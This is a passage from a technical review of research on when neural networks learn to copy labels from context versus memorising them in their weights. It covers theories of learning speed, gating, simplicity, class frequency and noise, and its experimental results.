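Networks with neither attention nor recurrence can also solve Reddy's task. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) tested multilayer perceptrons, feed-forward networks that receive the whole sequence at once. With 2,048 classes and enough computation, the perceptrons reached nearly zero loss, as the transformers did. With less computation, many got stuck at the loss expected from guessing between the two labels in the context, so something like the slow phase also occurs without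 attention. As the number of classes grew, these networks also shifted from memorising to using the context, but they needed somewhat more classes than the transformers did.

In-context learning without attention can also occur outside neural networks. Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it in simulated chemical systems (*In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*).

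### Why networks without attention often memorise instead

Work on state-space models suggests one reason a network may fail to learn copying even though it could represent the operation. These models, such as Mamba, compress the sequence into a fixed-size summary. Many use gating, which makes older information fade at each step.

Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, analysed a simplified model of this kind. There are P items, each with a usual label of +1 or −1, but each label in the context is flipped with probability f, and the model must give the label shown. Memorising therefore succeeds on a fraction 1 − f of the sequences, and only copying gets them all right. Let s be the share of the signal from the matching item that remains when the model reaches the query. At the start of training, the contribution of copying grows faster than that of memorising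 by a factor of

Ps²/[(1 − 2f)(1 + s)²].

With 100 items and 10% of labels flipped, this factor is about 31 if nothing fades (s = 1). If only 5% of the signal remains, the factor drops to 0.28 and memorising gets ahead. The model eventually learns to copy, but Tong and colleagues show that the time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/[s log(1/s)]. Since s shrinks exponentially with the distance between the matching item and the query, this can take longer than any practical training run.

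This could help explain why the LSTMs, which also have gates, failed in 2022. It can't be the whole explanation, because the simple recurrent networks failed too and have no gates. Removing the gating isn't an obvious remedy, because in the same study stronger gating helped models handle sequences longer than those in training by keeping irrelevant items from piling up in the summary.

Tong and colleagues found a similar effect in Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters, which had to call a software tool from a list in the prompt. Weakening the gating before the final stage of training made the models moderately more accurate and less likely to call a tool that wasn't on the list.

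Network size also matters. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) analyzed a prediction task in which the relevant input may lie anywhere in the history. They proved that when a model must find that input by its content, a class of state-space models needs exponentially greater width than standard attention to perform equally well. When the input is at a known distance, state-space models need less memory than attention.

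An induction head uses lookup by position in its first layer, to attach each item to the label that follows it, and lookup by content in its second layer, to find the item that matches the query. If these results carry over to networks without attention, such networks should do the first step easily but need more resources for the second.

Attention is thus not necessary for in-context learning, but it makes copying easier to learn and lets a network do it with fewer resources. It is much less clear whether Zipfian data would give networks without attention both in-context and in-weights learning. The recurrent networks of 2022 and the 13 architectures of Lee and colleagues all trained on equally frequent classes. The GRU trained on a mixture of common and rare classes, but in the much easier task.

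### What small networks can't show about large ones

Reddy's network is easy to interpret partly because of its design. The classifier is its only feed-forward part, so the network has hardly anywhere else to store a thousand unrelated associations. Language models have feed-forward layers throughout, and we can't learn from the small network which of those layers hold a given fact.

A network with one head per layer also can't reveal duplication among heads. The network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2024 had eight heads in its second layer, and several became induction heads. Accuracy was about 98% when they kept only the strongest induction head, and about the same when they removed that head and kept the rest. An experimenter who removed one head at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered much.

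A network with feed-forward layers between its attention layers can also use the context to identify which stored rule applies. Gibson and colleagues generated each sequence from one of K random rules for moving between ten states. When K was small, the network averaged information over the whole sequence into a single vector that identified the rule, and a feed-forward layer then retrieved that rule's stored probabilities. Transplanting the vector from one sequence into a second made the network follow the first sequence's rule.

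This mechanism needs both the context and the weights, so it isn't purely in-context or in-weights learning. With enough different rules and a wide enough network, a simplified version could predict sequences from new rules without an induction head. A network can therefore learn in context without copying the way Reddy's network does.

Induction heads matter in larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in language models that were predicting artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, either because it had another way to use the context or because the researchers had missed some of its induction heads.

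In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models have heads that copy whole words by meaning, alongside the familiar ones that copy individual tokens. When they disabled the token-copying heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A label in Reddy's task is a random vector with no synonyms, so the task can't distinguish copying a label from copying its meaning.

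## What decides whether a network memorises its classes or learns to read the context?

When all classes were equally frequent, training on more classes made Chan and colleagues' networks memorise less and copy from the context more.

There are at least three possible reasons why having more classes favours reading the context. If a network has too many classes to fit in its weights, only the context can supply the labels. More classes also take longer to memorise, which gives the network time to learn to copy labels from the context first. Finally, copying is the same short rule for ten classes or ten thousand, while a memorised list gets longer with every class, and training may favour simple solutions until a complicated one fits the data much better.

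These explanations can all be partly right, but they make different predictions. If a network has enough room to memorise every class and still learns to copy, a lack of storage can't be the reason, but speed or simplicity could be.

### A network with room to spare

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied a simplified version of the Omniglot task in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*. Each of the K classes is a single item, a random vector of 63 numbers with a fixed label of + or −, and all K items are equally frequent. A sequence has N = 100 item-label pairs followed by a query, which is an exact copy of one of the 100 items. A network can therefore solve every training sequence either by memorising each item's label or by copying the label of the matching item in the sequence.

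The model has one attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network. One attention layer is enough because each item shares a position with its label, so the model doesn't need the first step of Reddy's induction head, which attaches the item to the label.

The network memorised the labels and failed the in-context test when there were far fewer than 10,000 items. With far more, it learned to copy and failed the in-weights test, and the change between the two was sharp.

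Nguyen and Reddy also trained the feed-forward part alone, and it memorised up to 10,000 items almost perfectly. That is plausible, because 10,000 binary labels take only 10,000 bits to store, and this part has a few hundred thousand weights. Lack of storage therefore doesn't explain why the full network switched to copying at around 10,000 items.

### Adding two answers together

To explain the switch, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model that keeps the two strategies apart and adds up their results. The probability of the label + is σ(m + a), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The memorising logit, m, comes from a feed-forward network that receives only the query. The attention logit, a, comes from the context:

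- a = w × (weighted average of the context labels, with + as 1 and − as −1)
- each pair's weight in the average is proportional to e^(β × similarity between its item and the query)

β sets how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and w sets how much the copied label counts. Both must be large for good copying. The similarity is about 1 for the matching item and about 0 for the others, so with N pairs, the matching pair's share of the attention is e^β/(e^β + N − 1). With 100 pairs, that share is 1% when β is 0 and 50% when β is about 4.6.

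Early in training, when both are still small, gradient descent changes them at these rates:

- dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)
- dβ/dt = (c₁/N)we^β

Here t is training time, and c₁ is the average probability that the memorising part, on its own, gives to the wrong label. The number c₂ lies between 0 and 1 and has little effect at first, because w is small.

Both rates start out low because of the division by N. The matching item is only one of 100, so at first it has little influence on the answer. But as either w or β grows, it makes the other grow faster. The result is a long plateau and then a jump, as in Reddy's earlier network.

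### Why memorising stops copying from developing

Training changes the weights only while the answers are partly wrong, which is why c₁ appears in both equations. At the start, the memorising part is guessing and c₁ is ½. Once it gives the correct label a probability of 99%, c₁ is 0.01 and copying develops 50 times more slowly. If memorising becomes perfect before copying starts to develop quickly, copying stops developing, even though the two strategies use separate parts of the model and their logits add up.

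Before the jump, this effect is one-way. The attention logit is too small to change the error much, so the memorising part learns about as fast as it would alone.

### How long copying takes

Suppose that w starts at 0 and β at a small value β₀. If we ignore the c₂ term, dividing the first rate by the second gives dw/dβ = 1/w, so w²/2 = β − β₀. Substituting this into the second equation leaves only β:

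dβ/dt = (c₁/N)√(2(β − β₀))e^β

In this approximation, β reaches infinity in a finite time, which corresponds to the jump. Integrating up to that point gives

2∫c₁dt = N√(2π)e^(−β₀).

The left side, which Nguyen and Reddy write as I_K(t), is the total error signal up to time t, and the right side is the total required for copying.

With an unlimited supply of different items, memorising makes no progress, c₁ stays at ½, and I_K(t) equals t. Copying then takes N√(2π)e^(−β₀) units of time, which is about 251 for N = 100 and β₀ = 0. The time depends exponentially on the starting value β₀, so it is about 205 if β₀ is 0.2 and 306 if β₀ is −0.2. These units are proportional to training steps, but the theory doesn't give the conversion.

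With a limited number of items, the error signal can run out. As the network memorises them, I_K(t) rises more and more slowly and may level off at a final value, I_K(∞), which can be read as the time needed to memorise K items. Copying develops only if

N√(2π)e^(−β₀) < I_K(∞).

This condition precisely distinguishes networks limited by storage from those limited by speed. A network is limited by storage if it can never memorise all the items. Some error then always remains, so I_K(t) grows without limit and copying eventually develops, however slowly. Some error can also remain because many items are very rare, as in some Zipfian data. If I_K(t) levels off, the network could memorise everything and is limited by speed, because the outcome depends on whether copying develops before the error signal runs out.

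Nguyen and Reddy measured c₁ in feed-forward networks given 500 to 50,000 items to memorise. I_K(t) levelled off for every number of items in this range, so their transformer was limited by speed at its threshold of about 10,000 items. I_K(∞) grew roughly as K^0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long to memorise.

### How the predictions did

The condition predicts how the threshold should change with the length of the context. At the threshold, the two sides are equal, so N is proportional to K^0.7 and K is proportional to N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. Nguyen and Reddy tested this and several other predictions on the original transformer:

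| | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold number of items | Proportional to N^1.43 | Proportional to N^1.41 |
| Time to learn copying, with new items at every step | Proportional to N, with a long tail of slow runs | Both confirmed, with about 100 random seeds for each N |
| Runs near the threshold | Copying develops early or never | Confirmed, with about 250 seeds |
| Contexts with exactly 50 labels of each kind | Copying fails more often | Confirmed, and the threshold is much higher |

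The first result is the most impressive, because the 0.7 came from networks without attention yet correctly predicted how a transformer would behave. By the measured exponent, doubling the context from 100 to 200 pairs would raise the threshold from about 10,000 items to about 27,000. The theory doesn't predict the 10,000, because it doesn't specify the constant of proportionality.

The third result explains why runs with identical data can end up with opposite strategies. Near the threshold, I_K(∞) is close to the total error signal needed to learn copying, which depends on the random starting weights. Because most of the error signal comes early in training, runs that need clearly less than I_K(∞) learn to copy early, and runs that need more never learn to. The few runs that need just under I_K(∞) learn to copy late.

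The fourth result is that a chance imbalance in the context labels starts the process. Suppose that 60 of the 100 labels happen to be +. The query is a copy of one of these 100 items, so its label is + with 60% probability, and averaging the labels is slightly better than guessing. This advantage pushes w upwards before attention can match anything. With exactly 50 labels of each kind, the advantage disappears. Depending on their starting values, w and β can then both become negative, which leads to a worse solution. Copying began in a similar way in Reddy's slow phase, when the network first learned to choose among the labels in the context.

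Another prediction relates the two test losses once the network has learned to copy. If copying succeeds with strength w, the loss on the in-context test is about e^(−w). In the in-weights test, the context contains no match, so the network attends to some other item, whose label is wrong half of the time. The loss is about w when the label is wrong, so the average is about w/2. An in-context loss of 0.01 therefore goes with an in-weights loss of about 2.3, much worse than the 0.69 from guessing. The measured losses closely followed this relation, so a poor in-weights result reflects both how confidently the network copies and how little it has memorised.

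### What the theory assumes

The calculation assumes that the query has only one match in the context, that different items have zero similarity, and that the two labels are interchangeable. These assumptions are reasonable when K is much larger than N and the vectors are long. With vectors of a fixed length, they fail once the context is long enough, because chance similarities add up.

A bigger assumption is that memorising and copying contribute separately. Nguyen and Reddy proposed their simple model because it contains the necessary operations, then checked its predictions, rather than deriving it from the transformer. In a real transformer, the attention output passes through the same feed-forward network that memorises, so memorising and copying could interfere in ways the model leaves out. The successful predictions suggest that this interference was minor here, but larger networks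 have many more parts that could interact.

Nguyen and Reddy also accept that storage may matter in other cases, and Gibson and colleagues later found one. In their task, a network predicts sequences generated by K random rules, and there appear to be two thresholds for K. Below the first, the network memorises the rules before a general solution can develop. Above it, the general solution develops first, after a time that doesn't depend on K, as in the theory for labelled items. Gibson and colleagues attribute this first threshold to how quickly each solution develops.

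They attribute the second, higher threshold to storage. Between the two thresholds, the network still memorises the rules eventually. Above the second, it seems unable to store and retrieve them reliably, so it should keep the general solution however long training lasts. The evidence for this threshold is less direct, because it comes partly from extrapolating how the time until memorisation grows with K. If they are right, the network first develops whichever solution it learns faster, and memorising can replace copying later only if the network can store the rules.

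### Weighing fit against simplicity

Wurgaft, Lubana, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use rational analysis rather than a model of gradient descent to explain which strategy a network learns. Rational analysis comes from cognitive science and explains behaviour as the best possible adaptation to a problem under limited resources.

Wurgaft and colleagues compare a transformer with two ideal predictors. In a noisy version of the labelling task, the memorising predictor has a complete list of the training items and their labels, and ignores the context. The generalising predictor compares the query with the items in the context and gives more weight to the labels of similar ones, so it works equally well for new items. They define similar pairs of predictors for two other tasks: estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a sample, and linear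 regression.

The transformer's prediction should then be a weighted average:

- prediction = σ(η) × memorising prediction + (1 − σ(η)) × generalising prediction
- η = gT^(1−u)ΔL − ln 2 × (C_M^v − C_G^v)

T is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. C_M and C_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. g, u and v come from fitting the formula to the transformer's behaviour. The two predictors get equal weight when η is 0, and the memorising predictor gets 95% of the weight when η is 3.

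The first term of η is the evidence from fit. It grows with training, but less than proportionally. If u were 0.5, four times as much training would only double it. The second term is the penalty for complexity, which grows with the number of classes because the memorising predictor needs a longer list. With more classes, the network therefore needs more training before it favours memorising.

A predictor's complexity is, in theory, the length of the shortest program that implements it, but no general method can compute that length. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compression programs and using the smallest result.

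They tested the formula on 72 sets of training runs, which differed in the task, the context length, the number of dimensions and the width of the feed-forward layers. Each set had 11 runs, with 4 to 4,096 classes (or urns, or regression problems). They fitted g, u and v to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of classes, and checked the formula against the rest. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for regression. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the agreement score for labelling was 0.92.

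That is a very good fit for three adjustable numbers, although it is easier to achieve because the researchers supply both ideal predictors in advance and because fitting v can partly correct for a crude measure of complexity. The formula fails at the start of training because, with T near 0, it would predict that an untrained network generalises almost perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors matches the transformer reasonably well.

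They also found that transformers with wider feed-forward layers memorised more and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty. This fits their account, but it doesn't count against the kinetic theory, because wider layers may memorise faster.

### Where fit and speed predict different things

The clearest difference is that the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues leaves out the starting weights, so two runs with the same data and training time should behave alike. At the boundary, where η is 0, each run should mix the two strategies equally. In the kinetic theory, the starting weights can decide the outcome, and runs near the threshold should split into two groups. Nguyen and Reddy's 250 runs did split this way, so fit and simplicity can't fully explain the results on the labelling task.

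The theories also combine the two strategies differently. Suppose memorising alone and copying alone each give the correct label a probability of 90%. A weighted average of the two is still 90%, but adding their logits gives 98.8%, because this treats each strategy as separate evidence. Testing networks on familiar items that also appear in the context could in principle show which rule is more accurate, but this would require measuring each strategy's contribution separately.

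If memorising fits the training data better, the formula favours it after very long training, because the evidence term keeps growing. In the kinetic theory, copying lasts unless training also penalises large attention weights.

But the rational account covers more tasks. A one-layer transformer can solve the urn task just by counting balls, without an induction head, and still shifts between generalising and memorising. A theory about how attention learns to match items can't explain that. Simplicity may often matter because a short general rule may usually take less time to learn than a long list, but the formula doesn't show how training gives simple solutions their advantage.

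### How much data an ideal learner would need

The general rule's advantage may also come from the data. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, criticise the rational account for assuming, rather than deriving, a preference for simplicity and a rate of learning. They calculated how much data each strategy needs in a task equivalent to the urn task.

Each document in this task comes from one of D topics, and each topic is a fixed set of probabilities for V words. The in-context predictor counts how often each word has appeared so far in the document, adds one to each count, and uses the resulting proportions to predict the next word. This works for any topic, including those not seen in training. The specialised predictor identifies which training topic the document belongs to and uses that topic's probabilities, so it first has to learn the probabilities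 for all D topics.

With D topics and a vocabulary of V words, even a learner that uses its data perfectly has a loss about DV/(2 × number of training words) higher than that of the finished specialised predictor. With 512 topics and 32 words, there are about 16,000 probabilities to learn, and after 160,000 training words the loss is still about 0.05 too high. The in-context predictor is much simpler to learn because it belongs to a family of rules with only V² = 1,024 adjustable numbers, however many topics there are. With enough topics, it therefore appears first and is later replaced by the specialised one. Transformers closely followed both predictions, which used no fitted numbers.

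This explanation works less well for labelled items. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiment, each training step has 128 sequences of 100 labelled items, so about 72% of 10,000 items appear with their labels in the first step. An ideal learner would know almost every label after a few steps. The transformer takes far longer because gradient descent is slow to store labels. Scarce data can therefore favour using the context in the topic task, but the threshold in the labelling task depends mainly on how fast the network learns.

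### Which ability appears first

A network sometimes memorises before it learns to copy. Musat and colleagues studied such a case in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Its vocabulary has 16 common tokens, which form fixed pairs, and 64 rare ones. Each sequence shows four pairs and then a query, and the network must give the query's partner. Tokens are rare with probability 0.9, and the vectors for rare tokens change with every sequence, so the network can't memorise them.

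Musat and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent makes the network memorise all the common pairs equally, because they are interchangeable in the data. One number therefore describes how strongly the network has memorised them. It is one of 28 numbers that together describe everything this network can learn. Only four of the 28 grew noticeably in training, namely the memorisation strength and three that correspond to the parts of an induction head.

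Memorising was nearly complete before the other three numbers, which form the induction head, had grown much. Memorising needs only one number, which improves the predictions as soon as it starts to grow, but the induction head's three numbers are useful only together. When Musat and colleagues removed any one of the three after training, in-context accuracy fell from about 75% to 5% or less.

They also calculated how much completed memorising slows down copying. Let r be the share of queries that are rare, and let v be the share of common queries whose partner in the context differs from their usual one. Memorising then multiplies the gradient that builds the induction head by

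r + (1 − r)v.

This is the share of the data that memorising can't solve, so it plays much the same role as c₁ in the kinetic theory. If common tokens always keep their usual partners, v is 0. Copying then develops at 90% of its normal speed when 90% of queries are rare, but at only 10% when 10% are. Burstiness speeds up this development, because the gradient is about three times as large when the relevant pair appears three times in a long context instead of once.

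The order might be different if there were more common tokens. The formula describes what happens once memorising is complete, but not how long that takes. This experiment had only eight pairs to memorise, while Nguyen and Reddy's network had thousands of items. The experiment also used a single random seed and ran for just 250 steps, so it shows that memorising can come first, but not how often it does.

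At the end of training, the network scored 77% on the in-context test but only 22% on the in-weights test, even though it had memorised the common pairs early on. When Musat and colleagues removed everything except the memorising part, in-weights accuracy rose to 99%, so the network had still stored the right pairs. Most likely, the induction head was adding wrong answers from the context, and these outweighed the memorised ones. Even weakly stored pairs can produce 99% accuracy when no other answers compete with them.

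## Which classes end up in the weights, and which are left to the context?

The theories of memorising and copying described so far mostly assume equally frequent classes, so a single threshold determines the outcome for the whole network. But in a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1, the most common of 12,800 classes is the query 12,800 times as often as the rarest, so the network has far more chances to memorise it. Bryan Chan and colleagues therefore analysed a model in which the choice between memory and context is made separately for each input.

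### Two predictors and a gate

The model has three parts. The memoriser, g, uses only the query. It keeps a separate table entry for every possible item, with a probability for each label. The copier, h, uses only the labels in the context, and averages them with more weight on pairs whose items resemble the query. A gate, α, mixes the two:

prediction = α × g + (1 − α) × h

This α is unrelated to the Zipf exponent. The ideal gate is 1 if the memoriser's expected loss on new data is no higher than the copier's, and 0 otherwise.

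The gate depends on the whole sequence, not just the query, so it can follow the rule of copying if the context has a match and recalling otherwise. The 2022 network did not follow this rule consistently.

### How many examples the memoriser needs

Suppose there are C labels and an item x has been the query N_x times. A standard way to fill in the table is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which adds one half to the count of each label. If x has appeared 20 times out of 20 with the same label and C is 10, that label gets a probability of 20.5/25, or 82%, and each of the others gets 2%. The memoriser's loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

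(C − 1)/2 × log(N_x)/N_x.

This excess shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. The copier doesn't improve in the same way, because some of its weight always goes to wrong labels in the context. If k of the L context labels are wrong, its loss is at least

k(1 − Cε)/(k + (L − k)e^(2√B)) + (C − 1)ε.

ε is a small probability that the copier gives to every label so that its loss stays finite. B limits how sharply the copier can favour similar items. With B = 1, a matching item can get at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of a non-matching one.

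Bryan Chan and colleagues plot these bounds for eight context pairs, ten labels, ε = 0.001 and B = 1. The item has its usual label 99.9% of the time, and the other nine labels share the remaining 0.1%. Even a perfect memoriser can't predict those exceptions, so its loss never falls below 0.0101. With one wrong label in the context, the copier's loss is at least 0.0278. The memoriser catches up when its excess equals the difference:

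4.5 × log(N_x)/N_x = 0.0278 − 0.0101 = 0.0177

The solution is about 1,930 examples. More wrong labels in the context bring the crossing point forward:

| Wrong labels among the eight | Copier's lowest possible loss | Examples the memoriser needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | About 1,930 |
| 5 | 0.19 | About 120 |
| 7 | 0.49 | About 30 |

The middle row has three correct labels, like the bursty Omniglot sequences.

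These numbers are rough because they assume the most favourable case for the copier and leave out terms of order 1/N_x, which matter most in the last row. In the least favourable case with one wrong label, the copier's loss is 0.142 and the memoriser needs only about 176 examples.

The factor log(N_x) describes the memoriser's average loss over all N_x examples, including the early ones, when its table was nearly empty. By exact calculation of the estimator's loss for the first row, this average falls below 0.0278 after about 1,500 examples, but the loss on the next example alone does so after about 210. A gate that compared the two predictors' current test losses would therefore switch much earlier than one that compared their average losses over all examples so far.

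The crossing point also depends heavily on B. If B were 9 instead of 1, the copier could concentrate almost entirely on matching items, and its lowest loss with one wrong label would be 0.0094, below the memoriser's 0.0101. The memoriser's loss might then never get as low as the copier's, so a copier that matches precisely enough could continue to handle even the most common classes.

### Learning the gate without seeing the test error

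The ideal gate depends on each predictor's expected loss on new data, which training doesn't measure directly. But if every training example is new, the model predicts each one before learning from it, so the loss on that prediction is a fair sample of the test loss.

Bryan Chan and colleagues use this in a training procedure with three updates per example. The memoriser and the copier each learn from their own loss, and the gate's value, α, is updated to reduce α × (memoriser's loss − copier's loss). If the differences in loss for some input add up to a negative number, the best fixed α for that input is 1.

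The proof uses regret, which is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Common gradient-based methods keep the gate's regret to the order of √(KN), where N is the number of examples and K the number of distinct inputs. Regret per example is therefore of the order of √(K/N), so training on four times as many examples halves it. The regret of the whole model is at most the sum of the regrets of the gate, the memoriser and the copier. If all three grow more slowly than N, the average loss approaches that of the best combination of predictor and gate.

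This shows that gradient-based training can find the gate, but not that a transformer will. K counts whole sequences, and long contexts hardly ever repeat. With two context pairs and the 1,623 Omniglot characters, there are about 4.3 billion combinations of classes, so a gate that treated each combination separately would learn almost nothing from a million examples. The gate has to generalise across sequences. The guarantee extends to gates that do this if they have finitely many parameters and a convex loss (one where every local minimum is a global minimum), but a transformer's loss isn't convex.

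The separate updates also remove the competition for the error signal that Nguyen and Reddy described, because the copier keeps learning from its own loss even when the gate doesn't use its output. The model can therefore predict which of two trained predictors should handle a class, but not whether a network will develop both.

### Two class frequencies

To test the predictions, Bryan Chan and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on data with two class frequencies. Five common classes supplied 90% of the queries, and between 5 and 495 rare classes shared the other 10%. Each common class therefore supplied 18% of the queries. Each rare class supplied 2% if there were five of them, and 0.02% if there were 495.

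As in Reddy's task, items were noisy copies of a class centre, which here was a random 64-dimensional unit vector. As in the GRU version described earlier, the context held a single pair by default, which matched the query's class 90% of the time.

The number of different training sequences ranged from 2^6 (64) to 2^20 (about a million). The standard run drew 1.6 million sequences, so it drew each one about 25,000 times from the smallest data set and once or twice from the largest. The regret argument requires the training loss to be a fair sample of the test loss, and with this much repetition in the small data sets, it no longer was.

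For the test, the researchers gave each common class the label of the next common class, and did the same among the rare classes. As with the swapped labels described earlier, the labels in the context then contradict the ones the model memorized. They tested memory separately, with the original labels and a context that didn't contain the query's class.

If a network gives the old label on the shifted test, it has relied on its weights rather than the context for that class, but it might still be able to copy the label from the context for a class it has never seen.

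With moderate noise and five rare classes, the transformer relied on the context when it had few training sequences and on memory when it had many. It switched to memory with fewer sequences for common classes than for rare ones. At data set sizes between the two switches, it recalled the labels of common classes and copied those of rare ones from the context. With 95 rare classes, copying started later but lasted to larger data sets, because each rare class had fewer examples.

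A second transformer, standing in for the memoriser, was trained only on sequences whose context lacked the query's class. A third, standing in for the copier, was trained only on sequences whose context included it. The main transformer's copying declined at about the data size where the memoriser's error fell to the copier's, as the gate model predicts.

Bryan Chan and colleagues also built the model itself, using small neural networks for the memoriser and the gate. The gate moved towards the memoriser once it had the lower error. They also examined the ordinary transformer's attention on 20 shifted test sequences. Its first layer attended mainly to the label in the context after training on 1,024 sequences, and mainly to the query after training on about a million. This change resembles a gate, but attention patterns alone don't show that the transformer compares two finished answers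 and picks one.

### Twenty common characters and 1,603 rare ones

The Omniglot version had 20 common classes, 1,603 rare classes and two context pairs, and it again drew 90% of queries from the common classes. At first the transformer copied labels for the rare classes, but it did so less as it saw more data. It never showed in-context learning for the common classes.

Over 100,000 steps of 32 sequences each, a rare class was the query about 200 times. A common class was the query about 720 times as often, and passed the rare class's total within the first 200 steps. Bryan Chan and colleagues suggest that copying for common classes would have faded by then, too early for them to observe.

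But the network may not have learned to copy yet. Musat and colleagues found that a small network could memorise a few common pairs before its induction head had developed. If the same thing happened here, the common characters were in the weights from the start rather than moving there from the context, and the network learned to copy only because rare characters still caused errors.

The bound on the memoriser's loss gives no useful estimate of how many exposures a character needs. With 1,623 labels, the multiplier (C − 1)/2 is 811, and after 200 examples the bound on the excess loss is about 21, while a uniform guess among the labels has a loss of only 7.4. The estimator learns slowly because it treats every label as possible for every item. After 200 examples with the same label, it would still give that label a probability of only 20%. That label would already be its top answer, so it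 could be accurate despite a high loss. A network can learn that each character has just one label, and then it needs far fewer examples.

In another experiment, the transformer trained on only one of the 20 handwritten images of each character. When tested on other images with shifted labels, it could still copy labels from the context for rare classes, and it again relied more on memory as the amount of training data grew. Its copying therefore didn't depend on having seen the exact image before.

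### Frequency or learnability?

In the gate model, frequency matters only because it gives the memoriser more examples. Bryan Chan and colleagues argue that where a class ends up depends on its learnability, or how accurately the memoriser can predict it from the data it has. A common class that is hard to learn should still be predicted from the context.

They tested this by doubling σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each of an artificial item's 64 numbers, from 0.2 to 0.4, while keeping the class frequencies the same. Even with the largest data set, the transformer now kept following the context for both common and rare classes. Items from different classes overlap at this noise level, so even perfect knowledge of the class centres would leave some errors.

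The noise was less of a problem for copying than for memorising because the context in this task holds a single pair, so the network can copy without matching items. Matching would be very hard at σ = 0.4, where the noise vector is about 3.2 times as long as the class centre. Two items of the same class then have an average dot product of only about 0.09, while the dot product of two unrelated items typically differs from zero by 0.125. If the context held several candidates, the same noise could hurt copying as much as memorising.

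The result did not carry over to Omniglot. There was no in-context learning of the common characters at any of the three noise levels tried, and the network trained only with useful contexts seemed to memorise them too. So high noise can keep a network using the context for a common class, but it doesn't always.

A further experiment made copying harder instead. The context had four pairs, of which one to four came from the query's class. The transformer copied at first when all four labels were correct, but neither it nor the stand-in copier ever learned to copy when only one was. This fits the table above, in which more wrong labels favour memory, although part of the difficulty here was learning to find the right pair.

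Label noise can favour either memorising or copying, even when class frequency and the amount of noise are fixed. Suppose there are two labels and each item has its less usual one with probability 10%. If the noise is independent in the context and the query, memorising the usual label is wrong 10% of the time, while copying the label from the context is wrong 18% of the time, because it fails whenever exactly one of the two labels is unusual. If instead the context and the query always have the same label, copying is never wrong and memorising still fails 10% of the time.

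Other studies also found that the balance between in-context and in-weights learning shifted when class frequencies stayed fixed. In Anand and colleagues' part-of-speech task, some words could be either a noun or an adjective, so the model could not classify them from memory alone. When the researchers removed these words, no in-context strategy developed. Chen and colleagues, who had nearly eliminated in-context learning by widening the image network, also replaced the Omniglot images with clusters of word vectors from Llama language models. They kept an exponent of 1 and 90% bursty sequences. The transformer scored 97% to 99% on the in-weights test and about 50%, or chance, on the in-context test. Because the whole data set changed at once, the experiment can't show which property of the vectors made the difference, but it does show that an exponent of 1 is not enough to produce both abilities.

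*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes a statistical test that selects between separate models by their measured error on held-out queries. For predicting air pressure around wings, the test selected a trained model over an in-context learner in all runs with 128 example designs. With 32 designs, it selected the in-context learner in two runs out of three. On two data tables with 128 rows each, it always selected the in-context learner. The crossing point therefore exists outside these artificial tasks, but the number of examples needed to reach it varies with the problem.

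### A case the gate doesn't explain

In the noisiest Omniglot setting (σ = 1), the stand-in memoriser never had a lower error than the stand-in copier, so a gate that picked the better predictor should have kept using the copier. But the transformer still lost its in-context learning as the data set grew. Bryan Chan and colleagues call this the most surprising result of the noise experiments.

One possible reason is that the stand-ins were separate networks trained on different data. Their errors may not match those of the memorising and copying abilities inside the main transformer, which had to divide its weights between the two.

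A second possibility is that the gate is too coarse. In 10% of the training sequences, the context didn't help and the network could answer only from memory. If the network can't sharply separate these sequences from similar ones with a useful context, learning to use memory on them will also make it use memory more on the others. Bryan Chan and colleagues describe this kind of spillover when they discuss why in-context learning fades, but they don't offer it as an explanation for this result.

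The third is that training doesn't always reach the better predictor. Tong and colleagues showed this for state-space models, which can keep memorising for a very long time when copying would have a lower error. The gate model leaves out this problem by giving each predictor its own loss.

The model also makes no clear prediction when in-context and in-weights learning can each solve every training sequence, and training runs of millions of steps in that situation gave mixed results. The model is most useful when one strategy has a clear advantage, as with very common classes or contexts that often lack the answer.

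### Common items also get a head start in attention

Frequency also affects how quickly a network learns to use the context. *In-context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2024) proves this for a one-layer attention model whose items are K orthogonal vectors. One dominant item makes up a fixed share of the data, and each of the others has a probability of order 1/K.

Each item's label is a number, and a new random rule sets the labels in every sequence, so the weights can't store any useful labels. The model has to learn to attend to earlier copies of the query and read their label. The context is long enough that it almost certainly contains every item.

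At the start of training, the model attends equally to all positions. Suppose K is 100 and the dominant item fills half of the context. If the query is the dominant item, half of the attention is already on matching positions, and training only has to increase that share. The number of steps this takes doesn't depend on K.

If the query is one of the rare items, only about 0.5% of the attention goes to its copies, and half goes to the dominant item. Huang and colleagues show that learning then goes through four phases:

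1. The model learns to ignore the dominant item. In the example, that item's share of the attention falls from 50% to about 9%.
2. This suppression slows down, and growing attention to the matching item takes over as the main change.
3. Attention to the matching item rises quickly, to about 48% in the example.
4. The remaining attention moves to the matching item and the error approaches its minimum.

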